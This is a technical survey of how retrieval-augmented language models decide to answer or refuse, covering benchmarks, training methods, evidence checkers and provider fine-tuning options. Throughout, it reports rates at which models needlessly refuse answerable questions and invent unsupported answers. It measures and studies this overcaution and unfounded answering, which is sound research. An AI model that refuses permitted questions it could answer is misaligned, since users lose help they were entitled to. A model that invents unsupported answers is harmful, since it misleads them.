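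Splitting the question and applying the gate to each fact works for the DeepMind question, because its wording shows what both searches should be. But often the second search depends on the result of the first. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The system must find that Frederick Douglass published it before it can search for his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass. A search that combines the newspaper and the marriage may lead to William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and the system may then use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

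Needless refusals also become more frequent when each fact has its own gate. L2R refused 19% of the TruthfulQA questions even when its knowledge base held all the answers. If each gate wrongly refused at that rate, independently of the others, the system would refuse about 35% of two-fact questions and 48% of three-fact questions despite having all the evidence.

Fine-tuning on single-fact questions does little to solve the problem. A model could learn to answer when the passages supply any of the facts a question needs, or only when they supply all of them. When a question needs only one fact, both rules produce the same labels, so the training data don't favor the stricter rule. Trust-Align labels a question answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, which favors the looser rule.

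### One passage or several

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared models' refusals when given one passage and when given several. They started with 200 questions that leading models answered well, 100 for each setting. Language models then introduced one of six kinds of defect into the question or its passages: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle.

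One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version says only "the company", and a new sentence in the passage mentions the Dutch East India Company, so the question no longer has a single answer. Each kind of defect has three levels of severity, and the model should still answer at the mildest level. Four models checked every altered case, and the researchers kept only the cases that all four approved.

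Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did best with one passage, refusing correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The drop doesn't measure the effect of extra passages alone. The two tests use different questions, and false premises make up 35% of the multi-passage cases but only 17% of the single-passage cases. A refusal also counts as correct only if the model names the right kind of defect. With one passage, for example, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals, but its accuracy in naming the defect was 54.1%. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. But wrong labels can't explain the whole drop, because with several passages, models also answered many more of the questions they should have refused.

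Missing information was among the easiest defects for models to recognize. They may have succeeded partly by guessing, because they used "missing information" as a default label when they misunderstood another defect. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens before responding improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

### Longer chains in live search

*HopRefusalBench* tests models that search repeatedly. Each of its 889 questions needs two to five steps, including one that no search can complete because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false or necessary context is missing. The researchers built the other steps from links between Wikipedia pages, so that the rest of each question makes sense.

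One question asks which country will host the 2050 edition of the competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. A model can work out that this is the Olympics, but no host has been chosen yet. Another question asks for the official language of that host country, which puts the impossible step in the middle. Each of the ten models could make up to eight searches per question, and each search returned three documents from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A refusal counted as correct only if it identified why the question was unanswerable. The table shows five of the models.

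| Model | Correct refusals, 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | Invented answers, all questions | No response, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 51.5% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 35.4% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.8% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2% | 19.0% | 14.8% | 19.0% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.0% | 20.9% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
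| GLM-5.2 | 27.3% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 51.2% |

All ten models refused correctly less often on questions with five steps than on questions with two. They did better when the impossible step came last. Qwen3.5 397B, the best model overall at 42.9%, correctly refused 55.4% of those questions, compared with 31.2% when the impossible step was in the middle and 29.6% when it came first. A model seems more likely to guess when it needs the answer for a later step.

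Some models also ignored evidence they had found. One question was about the release date of the first number-one pop hit by a scientist whose description fits Isaac Newton. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough information to reveal the mistake in the question, but the model then connected Newton with the singer Olivia Newton-John and gave the release date of her song "Magic".

Search reduced correct refusals in nine of the ten models, much as repeated search did in *DeclineCraft*. Qwen3.6 27B had the largest drop, from 34.4% to 16.2%. In one case, Kimi K2.5 correctly said without searching that Bo Jackson no longer plays professional sport. After seven searches, it took his role as an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox to mean that he still played for them.

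But search also reduced invented answers in eight of the ten models. For Qwen3.6 27B, they fell from 47.2% to 26.1%, because the model used all eight searches without writing a response on 54.8% of the questions. A developer could turn these empty results into refusals with a simple rule, but this might also block answers to many answerable questions. The benchmark can't measure that effect because it contains no answerable questions.

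The test is also only indirect evidence about how models handle missing documents, because its questions are flawed in ways that adding pages to the collection wouldn't fix. The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes and didn't tell them to refuse unanswerable questions. A suitable prompt might have raised the scores.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions with a benchmark called OverSearchQA. Search generally made the models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to refuse unanswerable ones. Unnecessary searching was more common in models built for complex reasoning, got worse when the search returned irrelevant text, and accumulated over the turns of a conversation.

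They also found that models refused better when the retrieved text included negative evidence. The *HopRefusalBench* results fit this finding. All ten models did best on false premises, which a retrieved page can contradict, and worst on questions with missing context, where no page can reveal the problem. Curators might therefore improve refusal by adding entries that state what the knowledge base doesn't cover, although neither study tested this.

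### Sources that disagree

Disagreement between sources is often a poor reason to refuse. Suppose one page on the bank's website lists an early repayment charge of 1% and another lists 2%. If the second page has replaced the first, the chatbot should answer 2%. If both are presented as current, it should report the conflict or refuse.

*From Evidence to Judgment* therefore trains models to work out how the documents relate before they respond. The model writes its reasoning in three stages:

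1. **Judge each document.** The model decides whether the document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant. It also notes the key fact and the quality of the source.
2. **Classify the relationship.** The documents may agree, add different pieces of the answer, express conflicting opinions or findings, include outdated information, or include false information.
3. **Respond.** The model writes an answer with citations, or a fixed refusal if the evidence is insufficient.

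The "partly supports" verdict helps when an answer combines facts from several documents. A model that can only choose between "useful" and "useless" refuses whenever no single document answers the question.

The researchers fine-tuned four models and tested them on 736 questions, 128 of which called for refusal. Without fine-tuning, the models' F1 scores for refusal were at most 0.429 with any of three prompts. With fine-tuning, they were at least 0.826. Giving three of the models worked examples of reasoning instead of fine-tuning them helped less, and each refused between 32 and 85 of the 128 questions.

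The way the test was built may explain part of this gain. All 128 refusal questions came from Trust-Align's data, which also supplied refusal examples for training, while the answerable questions came from other sources. A model could have learned to refuse when it recognized the style of Trust-Align's documents. Understanding how documents disagree seems to have contributed little to the decision to refuse. When the researchers told models the correct relationship between the documents, the average accuracy of that decision changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, though the trained models were already close to the maximum.

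Tests can also differ on the correct response to the same conflict. In *RefusalBench*, the correct response is to refuse if the passages give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, it is usually to give an answer that takes the disagreement into account. A developer has to choose a policy for conflicts before training a model or interpreting its refusal rate.

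### Questions with only some of the answers

A student asks whether a foreign degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The university's documents contain the answers to only the first two questions. The best response answers those two and declines to answer the third.

Scoring the whole response as either an answer or a refusal misses this option. By Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, the documents are insufficient, which suggests refusing the whole question, but Trust-Align's definition counts the question as answerable.

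The loose gate that fails for joined facts is suitable for questions with separate parts. Suppose each question has three parts, and the knowledge base has an independent 0.8 probability of containing the answer to each part. It can then fully answer only 51% of the questions, but it can answer at least one part of 99% of them. Refusing every question that the base can't fully answer would withhold many useful answers, so the gate should let partly answerable questions through as long as the generator declines to answer the missing parts.

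Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested whether generators can do this. The pilot study used five three-part questions, such as the student's, each with six sets of reference material that covered different parts. Two models answered each of these 30 cases five times. The first prompt only introduced the reference material. The second also told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part.

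| Model and prompt | Missing parts answered anyway | Covered parts with an unsupported addition | Covered parts needlessly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, basic | 71% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 6% | 8% | 7% |

The instruction almost eliminated invented answers to the missing parts. The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but when asked whether the sites' terms allow them, a model answered with an unqualified "no". A refusal check would miss such errors because the material does cover the subject.

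Overstatements are also hard to count. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses in the table. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, graded the same responses, the rate of unsupported additions with the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Claude and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The study used few cases, all written by one person, so it can't show how well the instruction would work in general. None of the cases required the models to combine two pieces of material, so success here is little evidence that the instruction would work when an answer does require it.

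### Collections with different scores, trust and access

A relevance threshold that works for one collection can fail for another. Suppose the bank's chatbot searches one collection of short questions and answers and another of long contracts. A contract covers many subjects, so its vector may be further from a short question's vector even if the contract contains the answer. The distances below are invented.

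| Collection | Distance if the passage has the answer | Distance if it is only on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions and answers | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Long contracts | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

No single threshold works for both the short entries and the contracts. A threshold of 0.55 works for the short entries but blocks every contract, while 0.95 works for the contracts but lets through every on-topic short entry, whether or not it contains the answer. The bank would have to set a threshold for each collection, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. A question that needs one fact from each collection would have to pass both thresholds.

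Confidence values cause a similar problem. If two departments assign them differently, L2R's gate will favor entries from the department that assigns higher values, because it divides distance by confidence. Confidence also drops when facts are combined. If two entries each have an 80% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that both are true is 64%. L2R's gate uses only the best entry, so it doesn't account for this drop. The source-quality labels in *From Evidence to Judgment* don't solve the problem either, because they are rough categories based on web addresses and don't rank publishers by credibility.

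Whether a question is answerable can depend on the user's access rights. If only managers may read the contracts, the chatbot should answer a question about them for a manager and refuse it for a clerk. It has to remove restricted documents before they reach the generator, which could otherwise reveal their contents. A test then needs to label the same question "answer" for the manager and "refuse" for the clerk.

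In *PAGE-RAG*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searches both the original text and a knowledge graph, and refuses if it judges the combined evidence insufficient. It refused all 24 unanswerable questions about two book-length collections, compared with 4 of 24 without the evidence requirement. The test is small, so a system that correctly refused 90% of such questions would still have an 8% chance of a perfect score. The researchers see refusal as a first step towards managing access, because a system that answers only from the evidence available to the current user won't fill the gaps from elsewhere. They did not build or test a full permission system.

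### Training on evidence that becomes sufficient

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, train a model to notice when the last necessary fact arrives. They present each question with four levels of evidence. For the DeepMind question, the levels could be:

| Level | Sources | Target response |
|---|---|---|
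| 0 | DeepMind has its headquarters in London. | Refusal |
| 1 | DeepMind was founded in 2010. | Refusal |
| 2 | DeepMind was founded in 2010. OpenAI was founded in 2015. | Yes |
| 3 | The level 2 sources, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. | Yes |

The question stays the same, so the model can't learn the correct response from the question alone. At level 1, the source is on topic and contains one of the two facts, which makes it a particularly hard negative.

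Training begins with ordinary SFT on the target responses. It also uses a score that compares the probabilities of answering and refusing:

s = log P(answer) − log P(refusal)

A positive score means that the model prefers to answer. An extra penalty applies to the change between levels 1 and 2:

penalty = max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂)

The penalty is zero only if the score is at or below −m at level 1 and at or above m at level 2, where the margin m is a positive number. Suppose m is 1, and at level 1 the model gives the answer a probability of 30% and refusal 20%. Then s₁ is 0.41, and the first part of the penalty is 1.41. If the probabilities at level 2 are 60% and 10%, s₂ is 1.79 and the second part is 0. Training therefore concentrates on making the model refuse at level 1.

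Three more penalties discourage answering at levels 0 and 1, losing confidence when level 3 adds redundant text, and refusing ordinary answerable questions.

The researchers built chains for 2,400 questions from three similar datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and trained Qwen2.5 3B on the chains. They compared the method with two others that used the same chains. One trains a special refusal token without linking the levels. The other follows R-Tuning and labels each example "sure" or "unsure".

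| Result | Evidence chains | Refusal token | Sure or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at levels 0 and 1 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers to answer at level 2 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 57.0% |
| Still prefers to answer at level 3, without a large drop | 71.9% | 90.4% | 45.6% |
| First prefers to answer at exactly level 2 | 80.7% | 78.1% | 41.2% |
| Unsupported answers to separate unanswerable questions | 9.5% | 10.1% | 16.3% |
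| Needless refusals of ordinary questions | 23.4% | 23.6% | 24.7% |

Evidence chains were slightly better at finding the right level, but the simpler refusal token was much better at answering when the evidence was sufficient. The small advantage for evidence chains was measured on one model trained once, so another run could reverse it. Both methods needlessly refused almost a quarter of ordinary questions.

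The method did worst on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where combining facts from different sources matters most. It gave unsupported answers to 18.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 16.7% for the refusal token. Sato and colleagues attribute this to texts that mention the right people or things but lack the fact that connects them. They also limited the evidence to 1,400 characters, less than one typical chunk in *DeclineCraft*. A missing fact is harder to notice in a real prompt with several chunks.

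### Checking each reasoning step

*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the evidence as it is and checks each step the model takes. The checker looks for three kinds of gap and links each to a repair. If a step contradicts the evidence or pursues the wrong target, the model should retract it. If the evidence is about something else, the model should search again. If the evidence is relevant but doesn't establish the claim, the model should search for the missing link.

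The checker has up to five stages:

1. A language model checks that the step concerns the right subject and relation.
2. If the step says that the answer can't be determined, the language model checks that the evidence justifies this.
3. The language model checks that the retrieved text is about the right subject and copies out a supporting quotation.
4. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares the quotation with the claim.
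5. If the final answer has no supporting quotation, the smaller model looks for support in the results of earlier searches.

In the DeepMind example, the quotation "DeepMind was founded in 2010" neither implies nor contradicts the claim that DeepMind was founded before OpenAI. Stage 4 should therefore report a missing link and prompt a search for OpenAI's founding date.

Ji and colleagues tested the StepGap checker on 181 steps that people had labelled. Its F1 score was 72.0, compared with 70.1 for a version that used a language model at every stage, a difference well within the margin of error. The published figures imply that StepGap found 76 of 104 gaps and wrongly flagged 31 of the 77 sound steps. A checker that flagged every step would score 73.0, because most steps had gaps. StepGap separates sound steps from those with gaps, but not reliably enough to act as a gate by itself. Only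 nine of the labelled steps had a missing link, the gap that matters most for joined facts, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well StepGap detects it.

The researchers also used the checker to set rewards in reinforcement learning. A step without a gap earned 0.20, and a missing link lost 0.05. After a missing link, searching with a new query earned 0.10, and answering straight away lost 0.15. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's share of exact answers from 32.1% to 35.4% over three runs. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share from 28.1% to 25.4%, possibly because the researchers had tuned the rewards for Qwen.

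These rewards teach a model to search again when a fact is missing, which helps only if the collection contains that fact. The main test measures exact answers and gives no credit for refusal. If the fact doesn't exist, a model trained to keep searching may use up its searches without refusing, as some models did in *HopRefusalBench*.

### Checking the evidence as a set

Wei, Huang and colleagues found that when searching improves, deciding whether to answer can become the main difficulty. Their system, ExecutionRAG, keeps a list of the smaller questions it still needs to answer. Each search targets one of these, and the system normally answers the main question only after resolving them all. If it runs out of searches, it gives a partial answer and lists the questions that still lack support.

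They tested the list on 1,000 answerable questions from MuSiQue, without changing the search method or the generator. Wrong answers for which the search had missed a necessary passage fell from 383 to 274, but the total number of errors barely changed, from 577 to 572. Reasoning errors, including cases where the model closed an item too early, rose from 8% to 21% of all errors, and refusals rose from 12% to 17%. Some of the increase in reasoning errors comes from better record-keeping, because the list shows when the model stopped too early. With another embedding model, errors with a missing passage fell from 382 to 234, and the remaining errors shifted in the same way.

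A separate check could stop the model from answering too early. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, explain why such a check can't simply score each passage and combine the results. Taking the highest score approves an answer when one passage looks convincing but another necessary fact is missing. If the scores are averaged, several neutral passages can hide one that contradicts the answer.

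SURE-RAG checks a proposed answer in four steps:

1. A small language model reads the question, the proposed answer and one passage at a time. It estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither.
2. The system summarizes these results for the whole set. It records whether the answer has support, the strongest support and contradiction, the average share of neutral evidence, and how much the passages disagree.
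3. A simple classifier uses the summary to label the answer supported, contradicted or insufficiently supported.
4. The system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the probability that the answer is supported. It gives the answer only if the label is "supported" and the result reaches a threshold.

The researchers built 4,026 test and training cases from 900 HotpotQA questions. Some cases had all the necessary facts, some lacked one, and others had only on-topic or irrelevant passages. The last group paired an altered answer with good evidence that contradicted it. The next table gives the F1 score averaged over the three labels.

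| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| SURE-RAG | 0.908 |
| Small model that reads all passages together | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.728 |
| Average of separate passage scores | 0.652 |

Considering the whole set of passages together clearly helped, but SURE-RAG's elaborate summary scored only slightly higher than a model that read all the passages at once. Its main advantage over that model is that people can inspect the separate scores. The classifier may have learned how much support to expect from HotpotQA, whose questions typically combine facts from two articles. It could then classify a question that needs four facts as sufficiently supported when it has only two.

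Even on its own kind of data, the system often misjudged which answers to give. At 30% coverage, it reduced the risk from 25.9% to 16.4%, so about one in six of the answers it gave still lacked proper support.

Qiu and colleagues then tested SURE-RAG, with its thresholds unchanged, on HaluBench, a collection of answers that are faithful or unfaithful to a text. SURE-RAG's F1 score for detecting unfaithful answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o, which it had beaten on the HotpotQA cases. A team using such a check would need labelled examples from its own documents, including questions for which exactly one necessary fact is missing.

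## Refusal with models whose weights are closed

Checks such as RINSE and SURE-RAG work with any generator because they use only the question, the passages and sometimes the answer. Training a generator to refuse is harder if it is a black-box model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude models. Their providers hide the weights and internal states, and developers can reach the models only through an interface that returns text.

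### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much access to the generator they need:

| Access | What it allows | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reading a response and asking follow-up questions | Refusal instructions, L2R, RINSE, SURE-RAG, and the three substitutes described below |
| Repeated samples | Counting how often responses agree | The two-stage confidence method of Zhou and colleagues |
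| Token probabilities | Measuring how likely the model found its own answer | Perplexity |
| Weights | Changing the model or reading its internal states | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, classifiers that read internal states |

Perplexity is one of the measures that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, compare with their own method. For an answer of T tokens,

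perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × [log P(t₁) + … + log P(t_T)])

An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 90% and 40% has a perplexity of 1.67, where 1 means complete certainty. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found that simple measures such as perplexity only partly predict whether an answer is correct.

Developers can sample a model repeatedly through any interface, but the samples are informative only if the responses can vary. They usually control how much the responses vary with a setting called temperature. Google Cloud ignores custom temperatures for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so developers have to accept the default.

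Without access to the weights, a developer can't use DPO or reinforcement learning at all, because both methods work by changing them.

Closed weights affect a curated knowledge base much less than they affect fine-tuned refusal. L2R worked with GPT-3.5 through an API because its search and its threshold lie outside the model. However, a prompt can't guarantee that the model ignores what it learned in training, as L2R's answer about the letters in "NIKE" showed. Asking the model for a citation doesn't establish where the answer came from, because the model generates the citation too. A separate model can check whether the cited passage supports the answer, which is enough for the documents-only standard.

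### Fine-tuning through the provider

Some providers train closed models on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer uploads at least ten prompts with the desired responses and chooses a base model. OpenAI then adjusts the weights and returns the name of a new model, which the customer uses through the same interface.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, it has also turned away organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January, so a version trained on 5 January would be usable for only nine days.

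Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets customers fine-tune Amazon's Nova models and several open Llama models. In July 2026, the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* was Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could train only in AWS's Oregon region. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, the model reached the end of its life there on 10 September. AWS also offers reinforcement learning, which it announced in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). The advertised gain is for accuracy in general, so it gives little information about refusal.

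Google offers the widest choice of training methods, with SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning for Gemini, although not every model supports every method. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list SFT for Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. The entries for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, released the same month, do not mention tuning. Customers may therefore have to choose between the newest models and ones they can tune.

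Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes tuning on examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response, so a customer could upload pairs like Trust-Align's. Google recommends SFT on the preferred responses first. The customer supplies the data but not the loss function, so they couldn't add Divide-Then-Align's extra loss terms or the penalties that link levels of evidence. Google bills for each prompt twice and each response once. If each prompt had 2,000 tokens and its two responses had 60 tokens combined, Trust-Align's 19,000 pairs would come to about 77 million tokens.

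For reinforcement learning, customers define their own reward, for example with a Python program or a Gemini model that grades responses. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, which fits TruthRL's scheme of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. To make the penalty for an error three times the reward for a correct answer, a customer could use 1/3, 0 and −1.

In June 2026, this service covered only Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google trained and served the tuned models in the United States. A tuned model costs 1.5 times as much to use as the base model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Trust-Align, Divide-Then-Align, TruthRL and GRACE all report results from training open models, so they don't show how well Gemini would learn to refuse through these services.

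### When the provider replaces the model

Providers regularly retire closed models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for one early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 23 October 2026 for the last version and all fine-tuned ones. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, only three months before the shutdown.

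A customer who fine-tuned the retired model has to fine-tune its replacement, and refusal labels based on the old model's errors may not fit the new one. Suppose the old model got 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the replacement answers 150 of those correctly but fails on 50 that the old model answered correctly, 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

Changing the search method can have the same effect if the labels depend on the passages as well as the model. Chen and colleagues, whose method appears below, use labels of this kind. In their tests, Mistral 7B answered 1,830 of 3,610 questions correctly with embedding search but only 1,063 with keyword search. Switching the search method therefore changed at least 767 labels, with the same model and questions.

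When the model changes, a team can reuse its questions and reference answers to test the new one. Divide-Then-Align samples ten responses per question, so relabelling 10,000 questions would take 100,000 responses. Labels based only on the documents avoid this work. A team that runs an open model can also keep the same weights for as long as it likes.

### Counterfactual prompting

Developers who can't train a model can instead test whether it stands by its answer. Chen and colleagues do this with counterfactual prompting, which asks the model to imagine that its answer is wrong:

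1. The model answers the question from the retrieved passages.
2. One follow-up tells it to assume that the answer is wrong because the passages are poor. The model selects passages again and writes a new answer.
3. Another tells it to assume that it misused the passages. It rereads them and writes a new answer.
4. A program compares each new answer with the original. If they match, the verdict is "keep". If not, it is "discard".
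5. If both verdicts agree, the system follows them. If they differ, the system tells the model that its answer is probably wrong, for the reason that led to the "discard" verdict, and the model decides whether to keep it.

In another version of step 5, the model estimates the probability that each new answer is correct, and the system follows the verdict with the higher probability. In both versions, an answer of "unknown" counts as a refusal even if the verdict is "keep".

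Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, both long surpassed by newer models. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on 7,785 TriviaQA questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 5,551 | 2,234 | 0 |
| Ask the model to revise its answer if it is unsure; refuse if it does | 5,392 | 1,485 | 908 |
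| Ask for a probability and refuse below 60% | 5,236 | 1,284 | 1,265 |
| Let the model reply "Unknown" | 4,923 | 954 | 1,908 |
| Counterfactual prompting | 4,407 | 774 | 2,604 |

Counterfactual prompting left the fewest wrong answers. Compared with letting the model reply "Unknown", it removed 180 more wrong answers but lost 516 more correct ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer is almost three times as bad as a lost correct one. Asking for a probability removed 950 of the original wrong answers and lost only 315 correct ones.

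On Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, the "Unknown" prompt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo lower risk and higher coverage than counterfactual prompting (34.7% risk at 65.3% coverage, compared with 35.2% at 53.2%). With Mistral, counterfactual prompting had the lowest risk on both datasets, again with the lowest coverage.

In a smaller test, the follow-up about poor passages caught 83.3% of wrong answers but kept only 52.5% of all answers, while the follow-up about misused passages caught 60.6% and kept 71.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in how it uses passages but can't judge their quality. The wording may also contribute to the difference, since telling a model to select passages again invites a different answer.

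In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked about the purpose of a revival meeting during the Second Great Awakening, a religious movement in the United States. It answered that the purpose was to inspire people to seek personal salvation and join or create small churches. When told to assume that its passages were poor, it replied that they did not contain the answer, and the system refused. The paper treats this as a success because the reference answer is "evangelizing". But the original answer describes much the same thing, so the refusal may have withheld a good answer.

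The comparison in step 4 also limits the method to short answers. Two answers match if they are identical, if one contains the other, or if their words overlap enough. A model could give the same long explanation in different words and fail this test. Repeating the follow-ups up to five times lowered both risk and coverage but barely changed the share of correct decisions.

### Combining sufficient context with confidence

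Another approach is to judge the passages separately from the answer. Joren and colleagues built a rater, a language model that classifies whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. They tested several versions on 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93.0% of the time with instructions and one example, and 87.0% with instructions alone. With so few cases, the true accuracy of the version given an example could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

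The simplest policy is to refuse whenever the rater labels the context insufficient. This suits the documents-only standard, but under the combined-knowledge standard it would lose many correct answers. The leading models in the study correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Sometimes the passages supplied part of the answer and the model knew the rest, and the rater also made mistakes.

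Joren and colleagues therefore combine the rater's judgment with the generator's confidence:

1. The generator gives its two most likely answers, with a probability for each. The system keeps the more likely answer.
2. A rater labels the context sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model trained on earlier answers, combines the two signals into an estimate of the risk of error.
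4. The system refuses if the estimated risk is too high. Moving the threshold changes the balance between coverage and accuracy.

The method measures a closed model's confidence by asking it to state a single probability. This is more affordable than the measure used for open models, which involves sampling 20 answers and asking the model to check them.

Written in terms of correct answers, step 3 has the form

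probability of being correct = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)

where σ is the logistic function from DPO and training sets a, b and c. The next table uses invented values of −2, 3 and 1, and a system that answers only if the result is at least 70%.

| Stated confidence | Context | Probability of being correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Insufficient | 60% | Refuse |
| 80% | Sufficient | 80% | Answer |
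| 100% | Insufficient | 73% | Answer |

In the last row, high confidence outweighs the missing evidence, so the method can keep correct answers that the model gives from memory but can also let through wrong answers it is confident in.

For questions that the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, the method raised accuracy by up to 2% to 10%. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at low coverage. The same model gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly and the regression gave the rater's label no weight.

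To save computation, the researchers obtained these gains with FLAMe, a smaller model that scored 87.8% on the 115 cases, instead of the 93% rater. FLAMe can't read long contexts, so they split the text into 1,600-token pieces and called the context sufficient if any single piece was. If one piece gives DeepMind's founding date and another gives OpenAI's, FLAMe could wrongly call the context insufficient for deciding which came first. A rater that reads all the passages together avoids this problem.

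The regression also depends on the generator. A new generator may output 90% confidence where the old one output 70%, so a team has to refit the regression on labelled questions. This is much less work than retraining the generator.

### Predicting whether a passage will help

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata train a small model to predict how useful each passage is to a particular generator. They create the training data by giving the generator a question with one passage at a time. Each passage then gets a utility score:

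utility = (accuracy + support) ÷ 2

Accuracy is 1 if a large judging model rates the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Support is a smaller model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the passage implies the answer. The table shows how the formula ranks four invented cases.

| Answer | Support from the passage | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Correct | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.45 |
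| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A passage that doesn't contain the answer can still score fairly well if it helps the generator recall the answer. The method is therefore closer to the combined-knowledge standard.

The small model learns to predict these scores from the question and passage alone. For each pair of passages, training penalizes the model unless it scores the more useful one higher by a set margin. A second part of the loss trains it to predict whether the generator will answer correctly. In use, the system takes the highest score among the retrieved passages and can refuse if that score is too low.

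One test question is about who sings a duet with the country singer Reba McEntire. Google's Gemma 2 9B correctly named Linda Davis when given a passage about the song, but named other singers when given two passages about McEntire's album of duets. All three passages are on topic, so a gate based only on similarity might accept any of them.

The researchers tested the method with five open models from 2024, on six datasets that included questions about things that don't exist. They report that it matched or outperformed methods that sample many answers, and used less computation per question. Because training uses only the generator's text, the method should also work with closed models, but these results don't show how well.

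Taking the highest score has the same weakness as L2R's gate when an answer depends on several sources. It can also cause needless refusals, because two passages that answer a question together may each lead to a wrong answer, and so get a low score, when the generator reads them separately.

The researchers train a separate predictor for each generator and dataset. With five passages per question, 10,000 training questions require 50,000 responses from the generator, and a team has to collect new ones when the provider replaces the model.

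### Comparing the costs

A clear instruction to refuse is the best method to try first. It worked well in Mohammadi's small pilot study and needs no extra responses. Google Cloud likewise advises customers to look for the best prompt before they pay for tuning.

To compare the other methods, suppose the bank's prompt has 2,000 tokens and an answer has 50. The provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and every response takes one second. A plain answer then costs 0.45 cents. The table makes these further assumptions:

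- The follow-ups in counterfactual prompting repeat the earlier conversation, and 30% of questions need the extra decision in step 5.
- The sufficient-context rater costs a tenth as much per token as the generator and runs at the same time. The generator's two answers and probabilities take 100 tokens.
- The two-stage method samples 16 responses with the passages and 16 without them, where the prompt has only 100 tokens.

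| Method | Generator responses per question | Cost per 1,000 questions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | $4.50 | 1 second |
| Passage-utility prediction | 1 | $4.50, plus running the small model | Slightly over 1 second |
| Sufficient context and confidence | 1 | $5.40 | 1 second |
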